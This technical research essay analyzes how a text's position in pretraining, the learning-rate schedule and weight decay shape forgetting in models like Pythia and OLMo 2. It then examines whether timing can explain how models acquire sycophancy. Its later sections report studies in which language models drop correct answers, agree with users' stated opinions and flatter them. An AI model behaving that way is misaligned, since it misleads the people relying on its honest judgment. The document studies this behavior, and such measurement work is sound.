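The factor $\eta_i\lambda$ depends on the learning rate at exposure, and the product depends on the learning rates afterwards. When $\eta\lambda$ is a constant 0.001, for instance, each step removes 0.1% of what remains of an earlier update, and after 1,000 steps about 37% is left. Those 1,000 steps, or $1/(\eta\lambda)$, are the optimizer's timescale. Dividing by the length of the run gives the timescale as a fraction of training,

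$$\tau = \frac{1}{\eta\lambda T}.$$

The coefficients can't fully explain forgetting. As weight decay approaches zero, earlier updates stop shrinking and the coefficients take on the shape of the learning-rate schedule. Early updates would then count most, yet Bergsma and colleagues find that models trained without weight decay also forget early batches.

They attribute the rest to drift. An update moves the parameters in the direction that lowered the loss on its batch at the time. By the end of training the model has changed, and the same movement may no longer help with that batch, or may even hurt. In a simplified mathematical model of training, they argue that this drift builds up with the later learning rates, each multiplied by the curvature of the loss (how sharply the loss bends around the current parameters). Their formula for the curve approximates it with a power of the training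 fraction $\hat t$, which runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end:

$$\hat{L}(\hat t) = 1 - c(\hat t)^{0.5}\,\hat t^{\,m}.$$

A value of 1 means no retention, and lower values mean more retention. The model retains little from early training when the exponent $m$ is large, no matter how large the coefficients are. Bergsma and colleagues find that $m$ is larger when the timescale is shorter and when the model trains on more tokens per parameter.

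### What the formula implies for a run like Pythia's

A researcher can read the peak learning rate and weight decay from a model's configuration file. For example, an AdamW run might last 143,000 steps, with a peak rate of 0.0003 and Pythia's cosine schedule. With a weight decay of 0.1, which *Straight to Zero* describes as typical, the timescale is about 33,000 steps, or $\tau = 0.23$. With a weight decay of 0.01, it is about 333,000 steps, more than twice the length of the run.

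| Position in the run | Learning rate, share of peak | Later updates, in peak-rate steps | Relative coefficient, decay 0.1 | Relative coefficient, decay 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.98 | 64,000 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.87 | 45,000 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 19,000 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 75% | 0.23 | 5,200 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.12 | 1,500 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.12 |

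The coefficients are relative to the largest in their column, and the calculation ignores the warmup. The largest contributions to the final parameters come from the middle of the run with the larger weight decay and from near the start with the smaller one, rather than from the last updates.

Drift determines whether the model also retains text from those positions best. If $m$ is 1, the formula predicts that the best-retained text comes about 70% of the way through the run for the larger weight decay and 62% for the smaller. If $m$ is 2, it predicts that retention is highest at the very end for both. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained on about 730 tokens per parameter, which favors a larger exponent and a curve that keeps falling to the end. The 12-billion-parameter model trained on about 25 tokens per parameter, so its best-retained text could come earlier.

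The formula needs a value of $m$ fitted on similar runs before it can separate recency from the learning-rate schedule. It would be simpler and more reliable to score a few thousand texts from each part of the run with the final checkpoint of a standard Pythia model. Lesci and colleagues' recency effect comes from step 95,000, when the learning rate was still about a third of its peak, so it doesn't describe the end of the schedule.

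### Tests of the prediction

Bergsma and colleagues computed 578 re-evaluation curves for models with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters, varying the learning rate, weight decay, batch size and length of training. Runs with the same timescale had curves of nearly the same shape, whether they reached that timescale by changing the learning rate, weight decay or batch size. Large changes to the optimizer's momentum barely altered the shape.

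They fitted the rule for $m$ on the 111-million-parameter models, then used it to predict the curves of larger ones. The average correlation between the predicted and actual curves was 0.984 at 610 million parameters, 0.987 at 1.7 billion and 0.986 at 3.3 billion, although only three runs were that large. Using the same exponent for every run would have lowered the correlation at 610 million parameters to 0.841. A rule fitted on linear schedules did somewhat worse on cosine schedules like Pythia's, with a correlation of 0.942, which refitting raised to 0.978.

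These correlations measure how well the formula predicts the shape of the curve, but not how deep the dip is. The dip became shallower as models trained on more tokens per parameter, so position may have little effect in heavily trained models even where the formula predicts the shape well.

Two of their comparisons come closer to separating the effects of recency and the learning-rate schedule. In one, they trained two 610-million-parameter models on the same data. For the first 80% of training, one model's learning rate stayed constant after warmup, while the other's repeatedly fell and rose. Over the last 20%, both had identical rates. The two curves soon matched in that last stretch, so the earlier schedule had little effect on how the models retained late text.

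In the other, they trained two 3.9-billion-parameter models with the same data, schedule and optimizer settings, and so the same coefficients. One model started from random parameters and the other from an already trained model. The curve of the already trained model closely followed the coefficients, while the new model kept little from early in its run. The learning-rate schedule can't explain that difference, because it was the same in both. An early text in an ordinary pretraining run is at a disadvantage partly because the model is still immature when it sees the text and changes so much afterwards.

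### When the newest text isn't the best retained

The clearest evidence against a simple recency rule comes from a 610-million-parameter model that Bergsma and colleagues trained on 50 billion tokens. Its learning rate stayed at the peak for the first 70% of the run, then dropped to 1% of the peak. After the drop, the loss on new batches steadily fell. But the finished model's loss on its training data was lowest on text from before the drop and higher on text from after it.

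An update just after the learning rate drops has about a hundredth of the coefficient of one just before. The last 30% of the run contains about 14,500 steps, but at 1% of the peak rate they amount to only about 145 peak-rate steps, so they do little to erase the effects of earlier updates.

A sudden drop in the learning rate also avoids the age-period-cohort problem. Texts seen just before and just after the drop are almost the same age and are followed by almost the same updates, so any difference between them comes mainly from the learning rate at exposure. Pythia's smooth schedule has no such break, apart from the brief warmup at the start.

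Bergsma and colleagues then tested whether the curve also shows where to place text for the most benefit. They trained ten models, each with the same 5 billion tokens of code-heavy text in a different tenth of the run. Loss on unseen text of the same kind was lowest when the code-heavy tokens came at the curve's lowest point. They found the same under two gradual schedules. That placement also gave the highest loss on general text, which the code-heavy text had displaced.

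Good retention of training text doesn't always mean better learning, though. Of three learning rates used to continue training the 3.9-billion-parameter model, the highest produced the deepest dip in the curve but the worst loss on unseen math text. The curve can be used to rank positions within one schedule, but comparing schedules requires separate evidence about generalization.

### How the schedule changes the value of late text

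Developers often save their best text for the end of training, when the learning rate is usually lowest. *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) credits Luo and colleagues (2026) with identifying the conflict in this practice, which is that the model sees its best data when its updates are weakest.

A declining learning rate can greatly weaken the effect of text seen late in training. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained 150-million-parameter models on 4 billion tokens, including 4 million tokens from a target domain such as math. They compared a learning rate that declined throughout training with one that stayed constant until a short final decay. When the math text came at the end, decaying over only the last 10% of the run helped as much as having 28 times more math text under the slow decline.

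*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) shows that changing the learning-rate schedule can reverse whether data is better placed earlier or later in training. In one set of its more than 250 runs, a 630-million-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on another 21 billion tokens, a tenth of them math. These runs all used the same amounts of math and web text. When the learning rate declined throughout the second phase, the model ended with a lower loss on unseen math text if the math started earlier, mixed with web text. With a constant rate, the loss was lowest when all the math came at the end.

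A researcher with only the first kind of run might conclude that late text has little effect on a model, and one with only the second might conclude the opposite, even though both had measured the effect of position correctly for their own schedule. The best results came from keeping the learning rate high after math text was introduced and decaying it only near the end. In all 19 of the paper's comparisons of decay lengths, the best decay took up 10% to 40% of the period that included math.

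The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar interaction. The developers compared a cosine schedule with a steady learning rate followed by a quick decay, each with and without extra curated text in the last 10% of training. The extra text helped under the steady schedule, and that combination scored best of the four. Under the cosine schedule, the score was slightly lower with the extra text.

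These experiments show that the effect of a text's position in training depends on the learning-rate schedule, even when the text is held fixed. Most of them measure performance on unseen text or benchmarks, not memory for particular documents, so they don't give forgetting curves.

Batch size can have a similar influence, because larger batches average out more of the noise in each update. In Zhu and colleagues' mathematical model, high-quality text is most useful at the end of training if the learning rate and batch size are constant, but its position makes no difference under one schedule of changing batch sizes. Zhu and colleagues also improved a 15-billion-parameter model by cutting the batch size when curated text arrived and raising it again later. Researchers should therefore treat any change in batch size during a run as part of the schedule too.

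### Recency in the OLMo 2 13B cooldown

*Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training* follows the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model through pretraining, cooldown and the averaging of several models' parameters. It reports a strong recency bias, with text from the cooldown becoming much easier to extract than earlier text even though the model had seen it fewer times. The paper presents this as evidence that models forget older text when training on very large amounts of data.

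Forgetting is a plausible explanation, but the learning rate, the text and possibly the model being tested also change at the cooldown. Bergsma and colleagues' formula, applied to this model's published settings, predicts a narrow dip in the re-evaluation curve that coincides with the final 5.7% of training, where Ai2 used its curated text. The schedule alone would therefore favor that part of the run, whatever text Ai2 used there. Bergsma and colleagues didn't measure the curve on the model itself.

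The text also differs. Curated text may contain more formulaic questions and answers, which a model can complete without having memorized them. Some kinds of text may also be easier to memorize, even when all the text is equally recent. In *For Better or for Worse, Transformers Seek Patterns for Memorization*, Panwar, Weiss and colleagues (2025) trained models for several passes over mixed datasets. The models memorized the parts of each mixture in separate bursts and in a consistent order, which recency alone couldn't explain.

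Results from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model illustrate the difficulty. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) tested whether checkpoints preferred the correct form of a word to the alternatives. The share of correct answers rose from 53% at the end of the first training stage to 64% after just 5 billion tokens of the second. According to the paper, this comparison can't separate the effect of further training from the effect of the new mix of text.

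The extraction rate for the cooldown text therefore needs a baseline measured on unseen text from the same sources. Earlier pretraining text needs its own baseline because it comes from different sources.

Averaging creates another problem. The released 7-billion-parameter model is an average of three second-stage runs with different mixes of text, according to *From Copying to Composition*. When runs are averaged, a document may have appeared at a different time in each run, or in only some of them, so researchers can't match the averaged model to a single training order.

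Averaging can also have some of the same effects as a falling learning rate. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) found that averaging recent checkpoints raised benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 points while the learning rate was steady, but the gain mostly disappeared as the rate decayed. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, text was often easier to extract from the averaged model than from any of the individual runs, even though the averaged model's loss suggested less overfitting. One possible reason is that extraction fails if a single token is wrong, and averaging may cancel errors that occur in only one run. Because averaging has its own effects, comparing an averaged model with a checkpoint from before the cooldown doesn't isolate the effect of recency.

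Banaei and colleagues avoided most of these problems by running a randomized experiment on the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. They found no clear advantage for documents inserted late in the final stage. When the learning rate falls to zero, the model has less time to forget late documents but also learns less from them initially, and the two effects may roughly cancel. This result doesn't contradict the 13-billion-parameter study, because that study compares the cooldown with earlier pretraining.

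A better test on the larger model would use one of the runs before averaging and compare texts from early and late in its cooldown, all from the same source and the same shuffle. This would hold the mix of text fixed, but position and learning rate would still change together.

### Ways to separate the two

The most direct solution is to train with the same data order under two schedules. A version that needs less compute starts from a checkpoint saved while the learning rate is constant and trains two branches on the same 10,000 batches, one at the constant rate and the other with the rate falling steadily to zero. The model saw all the texts from just before the split at the same learning rate, so any difference between the branches in how well they remember those texts comes from the later updates.

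The branches can also show what drives forgetting. In the declining branch, a text from just before the split is 10,000 steps old at the end, but only about 5,000 peak-rate steps have followed it. If forgetting depends on the cumulative learning rate, the final model should remember this text about as well as the constant branch remembers a text from 5,000 steps before its end. If forgetting depends on the number of steps, the match should be with a text twice that old. (Retraining with a reshuffled cooldown answers a different question, because it changes the order of the text instead of the schedule.)

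Without new training, a researcher can analyze only the texts seen during a long constant-rate phase of an existing run. These texts all have the same learning rate at exposure, so differences in age aren't confounded with differences in that rate. However, the model is still changing as it trains and may forget more slowly later. Comparing texts of the same age at several checkpoints would show whether this matters. The researcher still can't separate the effect of the number of later steps from that of the cumulative later learning rate, because the two rise together when the rate is constant.

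Pythia has no such phase, but its published checkpoints allow a weaker test that compares texts seen at step 10,000 with texts seen at step 70,000. Between steps 70,000 and 95,000, the learning rate adds up to the equivalent of about 11,000 steps at the peak rate. Counting from step 10,000, it reaches the same total between steps 21,000 and 22,000. If forgetting depends on the cumulative learning rate, the model should retain about the same share of its immediate gains on the early texts at that point as it does on the later texts at step 95,000. If forgetting depends on the number of steps, the share for the early texts should not fall to that level until step 35,000, which is also 25,000 steps after the model saw them.

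This comparison would need far more than the 100 sequences per group in Lesci and colleagues' panel, because it uses ratios of small effects. A match at the earlier point would support the cumulative learning rate as the better measure of age. A mismatch would be harder to interpret, because the model was also less mature at step 10,000 than at step 70,000.

Any study of exposure timing should report the full learning-rate schedule, the weight decay and the batch size. For each group of texts, it should also report the number of steps since exposure, the learning rate at exposure and the cumulative learning rate afterward. Other researchers could then check whether a forgetting curve from one run predicts forgetting under a different schedule.

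## Applying timing analysis to dispositions learned from many documents

A researcher studying memorization or factual recall can search the training data for the text or names involved, but for a disposition there is nothing so definite to search for. One example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user states. In a shuffled corpus, it almost always fails to look for documents that display flattery, find out when the model trained on them, and check whether the behavior follows.

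### One score per checkpoint

In a study of memorization, each text has its own exposure time and outcome, so Lesci and colleagues could follow 14,300 training sequences within a single run. A test of sycophancy gives one score per checkpoint, so a Pythia run provides 154 scores, all from the same model, and there is no comparison model trained on the same data without the flattery.

The 154 scores also provide much less information than 154 independent observations would, because each checkpoint starts from the parameters of the one before. Any two quantities that drift upward over a run will be strongly correlated, even if they are unrelated.

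Looking at individual prompts gives more numbers but doesn't solve the problem. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages on 240 short accounts of something the narrator did. They wrote the model's first verdict for it, either "wrong" or "acceptable", and then had the user disagree. They measured how much more often the model dropped the verdict after disagreement than after a neutral remark. This gives 240 outcomes per checkpoint, but no account has its own exposure time. All the accounts test one tendency, which the model presumably learned from the same documents, so a researcher can't divide the accounts into early and late groups.

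The pattern across accounts also changed constantly during pretraining, which can happen even when the average is steady. Huang and Cai first adjusted for the verdicts that a model dropped even without pressure. In the OLMo, Apertus and SmolLM3 families, knowing which accounts moved one checkpoint most then removed only 1% to 13% of the remaining error in predicting which accounts would most move a neighboring checkpoint.

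### Shuffling evens out exposure

Suppose a corpus contains $n$ relevant documents. The shuffle gives each an even chance of falling in the first half of the run, so the share seen by the midpoint averages 50%, with a standard deviation of

$$\frac{50\%}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

| Relevant documents | Standard deviation of the share seen by mid-run | Resulting variation in a score that shifts by 10 points over the run |
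|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 percentage points | 5 points |
| 100 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The last column assumes that the score moves in proportion to the share seen.

Exposure to a common pattern is just another measure of training time. Halfway through the run, the model has seen half of the flattering documents, but also half of the rude ones, the recipes and the chemistry. If sycophancy rises between steps 30,000 and 60,000, any of these could be responsible, and so could the model's general improvement at following a conversation. A regression on both exposure and step number can't separate their effects, because the two variables are almost perfectly correlated.

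Van der Wal and colleagues found that Pythia models began to learn grammatical gender agreement between steps 100 and 1,000. At about the same time, the models shifted suddenly toward words for men when completing simple templates. The timing shows that this gender bias appears early and alongside basic grammar, but it doesn't show which text produced the bias, because by step 1,000 a model has seen about 0.7% of the occurrences of every common pattern in the corpus.

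The same limit applies to measurements of a model's internal activity. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait. Researchers find one by subtracting the average activations during text that lacks the trait from the average during text that shows it. They then check that adding the vector strengthens the trait in the model's output. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) found usable vectors within the first 0.22% of pretraining for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. The vector for an "evil" persona reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humor had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

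They suggest that traits appear in order of how common and how simple they are in the training text. That seems plausible, but with only four traits, the effects of commonness and simplicity are hard to separate. Knowing the data order doesn't help separate them, because the model saw every trait at a steady rate from the first step. The dates are also upper limits, because the method only works once the model can write coherent text.

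### Deciding which documents count

The relevant documents for a memorized text are its copies, while those for sycophancy might include fan letters, customer-service transcripts and forum threads in which somebody gives in. Threads in which somebody politely keeps disagreeing might make a model less sycophantic. A researcher has to decide which documents are relevant before counting them, and two reasonable researchers could make very different lists.

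Mistakes in the list weaken an already weak signal. Suppose a classifier finds half of the relevant documents, and half of the documents it flags are irrelevant. Chance variation in the flagged count then has a correlation of 0.5 with variation in the true count, so the researcher needs four times as much data to detect the same effect.

The right list also depends on how the researcher defines the behavior. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages. Every base model (one with only pretraining) deferred to a claim in the prompt. Base models largely did not drop a stated answer when the user objected, but every model with further training did.

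Huang and Cai found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model did drop verdicts, and that an opposing opinion from the user made this 54 percentage points more likely than a neutral remark did. The two results may conflict less than they seem, because Huang and Cai wrote the first verdict themselves and the user's opinion named the alternative. But if "giving way" covers behaviors that start at different stages of training, one list of relevant documents can't serve for all of them.

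Spillover between texts is a bigger problem for dispositions than for memorization. Measuring a disposition means measuring how documents affect the model's answers to prompts they never mention, so no unexposed prompts can serve as a comparison group.

### Using chance fluctuations between checkpoints

Timing analysis may still work despite dilution, because a shuffle spreads documents evenly only on average. Some intervals between checkpoints will contain more flattery than others. If sycophancy rises more in those intervals, the flattery is probably responsible, because its placement was random. Whether this works depends on how much the amount of flattery varies between intervals.

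Suppose 1 in 10,000 sequences is relevant to a behavior. A 1,000-step interval in Pythia has 1,024,000 sequences, so it contains about 102 relevant ones, with a standard deviation of about 10. The whole run contains about 14,600. If these sequences together shift the behavior's score by 10 points, each contributes about 0.0007 points, so a typical fluctuation of 10 sequences moves the score by about 0.007 points.

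A test with 1,000 yes-or-no prompts has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1{,}000}} \approx 1.6 \text{ percentage points}$$

when the model shows the behavior half the time. The error is more than 200 times the size of the fluctuation. For the change between two checkpoints tested on separate sets of prompts, it is 2.2 points. Getting that down to 0.007 would take about 100 million prompts per checkpoint.

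The calculation assumes that every relevant sequence has the same effect, that the effects add up and don't fade, and that the researcher has identified all of the sequences correctly. Some of these assumptions could be wrong in a helpful direction. For example, if early documents matter much more than late ones, fluctuations early in the run will have larger effects than the calculation predicts. But the effects would have to be hundreds of times larger to close the gap.

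Rarity doesn't help much either. With $K$ intervals, $m$ relevant sequences in each and a total shift of $D$ points, a typical fluctuation moves the score by

$$\frac{D}{K\sqrt{m}}.$$

With only one relevant sequence per interval, or about 143 in the whole run, this is still only 0.07 points.

Excesses and shortfalls also accumulate. By the middle of the run, the model will typically have seen about 60 more or fewer relevant sequences than expected, which corresponds to a difference of about 0.04 points. This is six times the fluctuation in a single interval, but it builds up gradually, so it is hard to distinguish from any other slow change in the model.

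### Reusing the same prompts

The error of 1.6 points includes variation from the choice of prompts. Using the same prompts at every checkpoint removes much of this variation from the estimated change between checkpoints, just as subtracting each text's earlier score does in difference-in-differences. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of the change as $SE\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$, where $SE$ is the standard error at each checkpoint and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two sets of scores.

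Miller also recommends scoring the probability of each answer instead of sampling one answer, when the test allows it. If these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the standard error for 1,000 prompts falls from 1.6 points to 0.9. With a correlation of 0.99 between neighboring checkpoints, the error in the change is then 0.13 points, which is much smaller than 2.2 but still 19 times the fluctuation of 0.007. Under these assumptions, it would take about 350,000 prompts to reduce the error to the size of the fluctuation.

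When a test needs a full written answer, the researcher can average several answers to each prompt. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that randomness in the answers usually exceeds the noise from the choice of questions, so averaging can reveal differences several times smaller. Rewording one question ten times is less useful, because the versions aren't independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore resamples whole questions, with all their paraphrases, to calculate its errors. Miller found that ignoring such groups of related questions could make a standard error three times too small.

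Updates that have nothing to do with the relevant documents also shift the model's answers a little, and using more prompts can't remove those shifts from the measurements. In *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025), the scores of 1-billion-parameter models varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points on the same science exam questions during their last 30 checkpoints. One of the steadiest results was for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on trivia questions, where the standard deviation of the scores was about 0.2% of their mean. For a score of 50%, that is 0.1 points, or about 14 times the fluctuation a researcher would be looking for.

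Heineman and colleagues also found that longer tests brought diminishing returns. Scores on one automatically generated test with over 30,000 questions varied more between checkpoints than scores on any other test they compared, and more than scores on a 300-question sample from another exam.

Combining all the intervals in a run helps, but not enough. If the only noise is that 0.1 points, independent at each checkpoint, the estimated effect of the fluctuations across 143 intervals would be about 0.6 standard errors from zero. An 80% chance of detecting it would take around 23 runs with different shuffles and a perfect list of documents, or about 90 with the imperfect classifier described earlier. If the noise is 1 point, even a perfect list would require about 2,300 runs.

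Anyone who tries this anyway should run the same analysis on counts of several unrelated patterns, such as recipes or football scores. If recipes seem to cause sycophancy about as often as flattery does, the method is picking up noise.

### What several shuffles can add

PolyPythia's ten runs per model size are enough to study how much a disposition varies from run to run. They are less useful for explaining that variation, because the models are small and most seeds change both the initial weights and the data order.

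This approach works best when a disposition forms quickly. If the entire 10-point shift happens in the first 1,000 steps, which contain 102 relevant sequences, give or take 10, a typical fluctuation in that count would change the score by a full point instead of 0.007. Each run has only one such interval, so the researcher would compare runs. If other differences between the runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the correlation between exposure and score would be about 0.45, and detecting it reliably would take about 37 runs.

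But dispositions that form this early probably form because evidence for them is very common in the training data. If 1 in 10 sequences is relevant, the first 1,000 steps contain about 102,400 relevant sequences, give or take 300, and that variation corresponds to only 0.03 points. Gender bias is a likely example, since pronouns are common.

The available tests of bias may also be too unreliable for small differences in score to be meaningful. Biderman and colleagues saw Pythia's scores change erratically on CrowS-Pairs, a test that compares stereotyped sentences with less stereotyped versions, and couldn't tell whether the model's bias was changing or only the measurement. Scores on tests of gender bias also differed widely across the PolyPythia seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to weaknesses in the tests, such as few or poor questions, rather than to real differences in bias.

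Van der Wal and colleagues found that models differing only in seed agreed only moderately on individual questions, even on ordinary exams. On two sets of science questions, agreement was about 0.5 from step 10,000 onward, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, although the models' average accuracy was similar. So if one Pythia model gives a biased answer to a particular prompt, a model trained with another seed may not.

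Counting the original run, the PolyPythias collection has four 160-million-parameter runs that share initial weights but differ in data order. Comparing them can roughly check whether data order affects a disposition at all. With only four runs, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation of their scores extends from 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate, if the scores are normally distributed.

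Heineman and colleagues trained and released a set of 20 models that is better suited to this purpose. Each model has 1 billion parameters. Ten differ in data order and ten in initialization. Across their benchmarks, the variation due to data order was closely related to the variation among the last checkpoints of a single run ($R^2 = 0.86$). A researcher with only one run can therefore use its late checkpoints to roughly estimate how much a score would change under another data order. However, the benchmarks tested knowledge and skill rather than dispositions.

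Intermediate checkpoints are more informative than finished models here, because by the end of training the runs have processed nearly the same number of relevant documents.

### Estimating the influence of individual documents

Data attribution methods try to calculate each document's effect directly, without relying on chance differences in exposure. Biderman and colleagues suggest that researchers could use Pythia's records with influence functions, one family of these methods, to study how particular training examples contribute to bias.

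A simple version starts from a single update. Let $s(\theta)$ be the disposition score of a model with parameters $\theta$, such as the average log-probability of flattering answers minus that of frank ones. A plain update on document $x$ at step $t$ moves the parameters against the gradient of its loss, so the score changes by approximately

$$-\eta_t\, \nabla s(\theta_t) \cdot \nabla L(x; \theta_t),$$

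where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate and $L$ is the loss. The result is positive if lowering the loss on $x$ also makes the model more flattering. A known data order is useful for this, because it tells the researcher which checkpoint is closest to the model that actually trained on $x$. Influence functions go further and estimate the effect of giving a document slightly more weight on the model at the end of training, which requires an approximation to the curvature of the loss.

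This avoids the dilution problem, since a document has a gradient whether or not its exposure varies. It also relies less on the researcher's judgment about which documents are relevant, because the researcher can score every document and see which kinds score highest. But the researcher still has to choose the test that defines $s$, and the formula is an approximation for one small step. Later updates can undo the change or build on it. A high score is therefore a prediction about what would happen without the document, and the researcher needs an experiment to confirm it.

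For a diffuse disposition, the individual documents with the highest estimated influence may be mostly false positives. Suppose that the 14,600 relevant sequences each have a true influence of 1 unit, that the other 146 million have none, and that every estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 unit. About 330 relevant sequences and 198,000 irrelevant ones would have estimates above 3 units, so only 1 in 600 sequences above that cutoff would be relevant. The average over all the relevant sequences would still be very precise. Attribution is therefore more promising for comparing whole sources, such as forums and encyclopedias, than for finding the individual pages from which a model learned to flatter.

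Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used internal activations to compare datasets in this way. They had each model process 450 prompts in which a user states an opinion and asks a question, together with an answer that agreed or disagreed with the user. They took the average difference in activations between agreeing and disagreeing answers as a direction for sycophancy, and checked that adding or subtracting it changed the model's behavior. They then measured how strongly the datasets from each training stage activated this direction. In all three model families, the four highest-scoring datasets came from supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model trains on example prompts and responses.

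Yang and colleagues say that this doesn't prove causation. A text that contains flattery can activate the direction without making the model more likely to flatter. Essays criticizing sycophancy might also score highly.

### Small base models and later training

A small base model may hardly have the disposition that a timing analysis is meant to study. Biderman and colleagues found more gender bias on CrowS-Pairs in the larger Pythia models. Sycophancy is even harder to test in small models, because a model has to follow a conversation before it can defer to the user. Huang and Cai screened every checkpoint with questions that have known answers and marked the checkpoints that failed. Without such a screen, a rise in sycophancy may just mean that the model has started to understand the prompts.

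Results from a base model may also not carry over to the chatbot that developers build from it. Yang and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model after each stage of training, including preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse responses:

| Percentage of sycophantic responses | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer for a wrong one | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
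| Agreeing with the user's stated opinion | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Protecting the user's self-image | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |

Later training lowered one kind of sycophancy and raised the other two. Part of the change from the first column to the second may come from the format, since Yang and colleagues had to prompt base models differently and filter out incoherent answers. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model family and test.

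Averages understate how much the behavior changes between the base model and the released model. Huang and Cai tried to predict which moral accounts would move a released model most when the user stated an opposing opinion. For the six models in their main comparison, they first accounted for behavior without pressure. The base model's pattern of responses to pressure then removed at most 15% of the remaining error, while the pattern from the checkpoint after preference training removed 85% to 98%. Even a perfect explanation of how pretraining documents made the base model yield would therefore do little to predict which questions the released model yields on.

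Other evidence gives pretraining a larger role. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) compared models that shared either a pretrained base or a set of instruction data, and found that their patterns of cognitive bias depended more on the base. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that persona vectors from early Olmo 3 checkpoints could still steer the released chatbot, although the "evil" and sycophantic traits weakened at the preference stage. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026), a measure of bias in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model rose from 17.8% to about 36% with supervised fine-tuning, then kept rising in later stages. Pretraining seems to supply the representations and some of the habits, while later training changes how strongly and where they appear. Researchers trying to explain a chatbot's behavior should therefore test both the chatbot and its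 base model.

### Where timing can still help

Timing is more useful when the exposure is concentrated in one part of the run. If all 14,600 relevant sequences fell within 1,000 steps, the 10-point shift would happen between two checkpoints, and a test with 1,000 prompts could detect it easily. Exposure is most likely to be this concentrated at the boundary between two training stages.

Huang and Cai observed a jump of this kind in Olmo 3. At the end of the first pretraining stage, an opposing opinion raised the 7-billion-parameter model's probability of dropping a verdict by 24 percentage points. By step 2,000 of the next stage, which introduced instruction data, the increase was 59 points. A change this large and fast narrows the search to what changed between the stages. The instruction data are an obvious candidate, but the developers chose when to introduce them and the rest of the mix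 changed too, so Huang and Cai say they can't isolate the cause.

Other results complicate the explanation. The pretraining data of Apertus, an open multilingual model, also included instruction-style text, yet the effect of an opposing opinion stayed low until supervised fine-tuning, when it rose from 10 to 27 points. In Olmo 3 itself, the tendency to give way to a bare challenge such as "Are you sure?" increased about 2,000 steps later than the tendency to give way to a stated opinion, while deference to an opinion in a single message barely changed. If instruction data caused these changes, their effect must depend on the type of data or on what the model had already learned. Settling this would require repeating the training across the boundary with different data.

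Timing analysis can also work for rare concepts, provided there are many of them. The shuffle might show how articles about obscure companies change the model's attitude toward each one, though it can't show why a model is generally suspicious of companies. Suppose a corpus mentions 2,000 such companies in ten articles each, all critical. Halfway through the run, the model will have seen an average of five articles per company, with a standard deviation of 1.6. If each article lowers a favorability score by 0.5 points and the scores otherwise vary by 10 points, a regression across the companies would find an effect about 3.5 standard errors from zero.

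This works because each company has its own exposure times and its own outcome, as each text does in a study of memorization. As with repeated texts, the companies need equal total exposure, and articles that mention several companies need separate treatment. The regression estimates the average effect of critical articles on attitudes toward the companies they criticize. It can't show whether thousands of such articles add up to a general suspicion of business.

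Researchers can also use timing to study a narrow behavior that comes from a few identifiable texts, such as answering an unusual phrase with a particular slogan. Suppose three texts contain the phrase, and each appears in a different interval of a Pythia run. If the three largest increases in the slogan's probability fall in those intervals, chance is a poor explanation, since there are about 477,000 ways to choose three intervals out of 143. The test needs only one score per checkpoint, but each exposure has to produce a jump larger than the ordinary noise. The researcher should therefore measure the slogan's log-probability, and choose the phrase and the texts before looking at the scores.

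## Retraining part of a run when timing alone cannot answer

Shuffling spreads the evidence for a common disposition so evenly through training that researchers have to change the training text to create a contrast. They can sometimes do this without a whole new run. They restore a saved checkpoint, continue training on the original text in its original order with one change, and compare the result with a copy that continued without the change.

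Retraining even a short part of a run can shift a model's score far more than chance variation does. In the earlier example, where 14,600 relevant sequences shifted a Pythia model's score by 10 points, chance variation between two checkpoints moved it by only about 0.007 points. The last 10,000 steps contain about 1,020 relevant sequences, and replacing all of them would move the score by 0.7 points if every sequence has the same effect. That shift is about five standard errors if the noise in each final score is 0.1 points, but only half a standard error if the noise is 1 point. In the noisier case, the researcher could instead add 10,000 relevant sequences, which would shift the score by about 7 points.

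### Replaying from a checkpoint

1. Restore the parameters, the optimizer's internal state, the position in the learning-rate schedule and the position in the training data.
2. Train one branch on the recorded batches without changing anything.
3. Train a second branch on the same batches with one edit. Keep every packed sequence at its original length, or all the later text will shift.
4. Test both branches at the same steps with the same prompts.
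5. Run the unedited branch again, to see how far two supposedly identical runs drift apart.

The difference between the edited and unedited branches estimates the effect of the edit on this particular model. An unedited rerun is a better control than the published final checkpoint, because rounding differences make a rerun diverge from the original.

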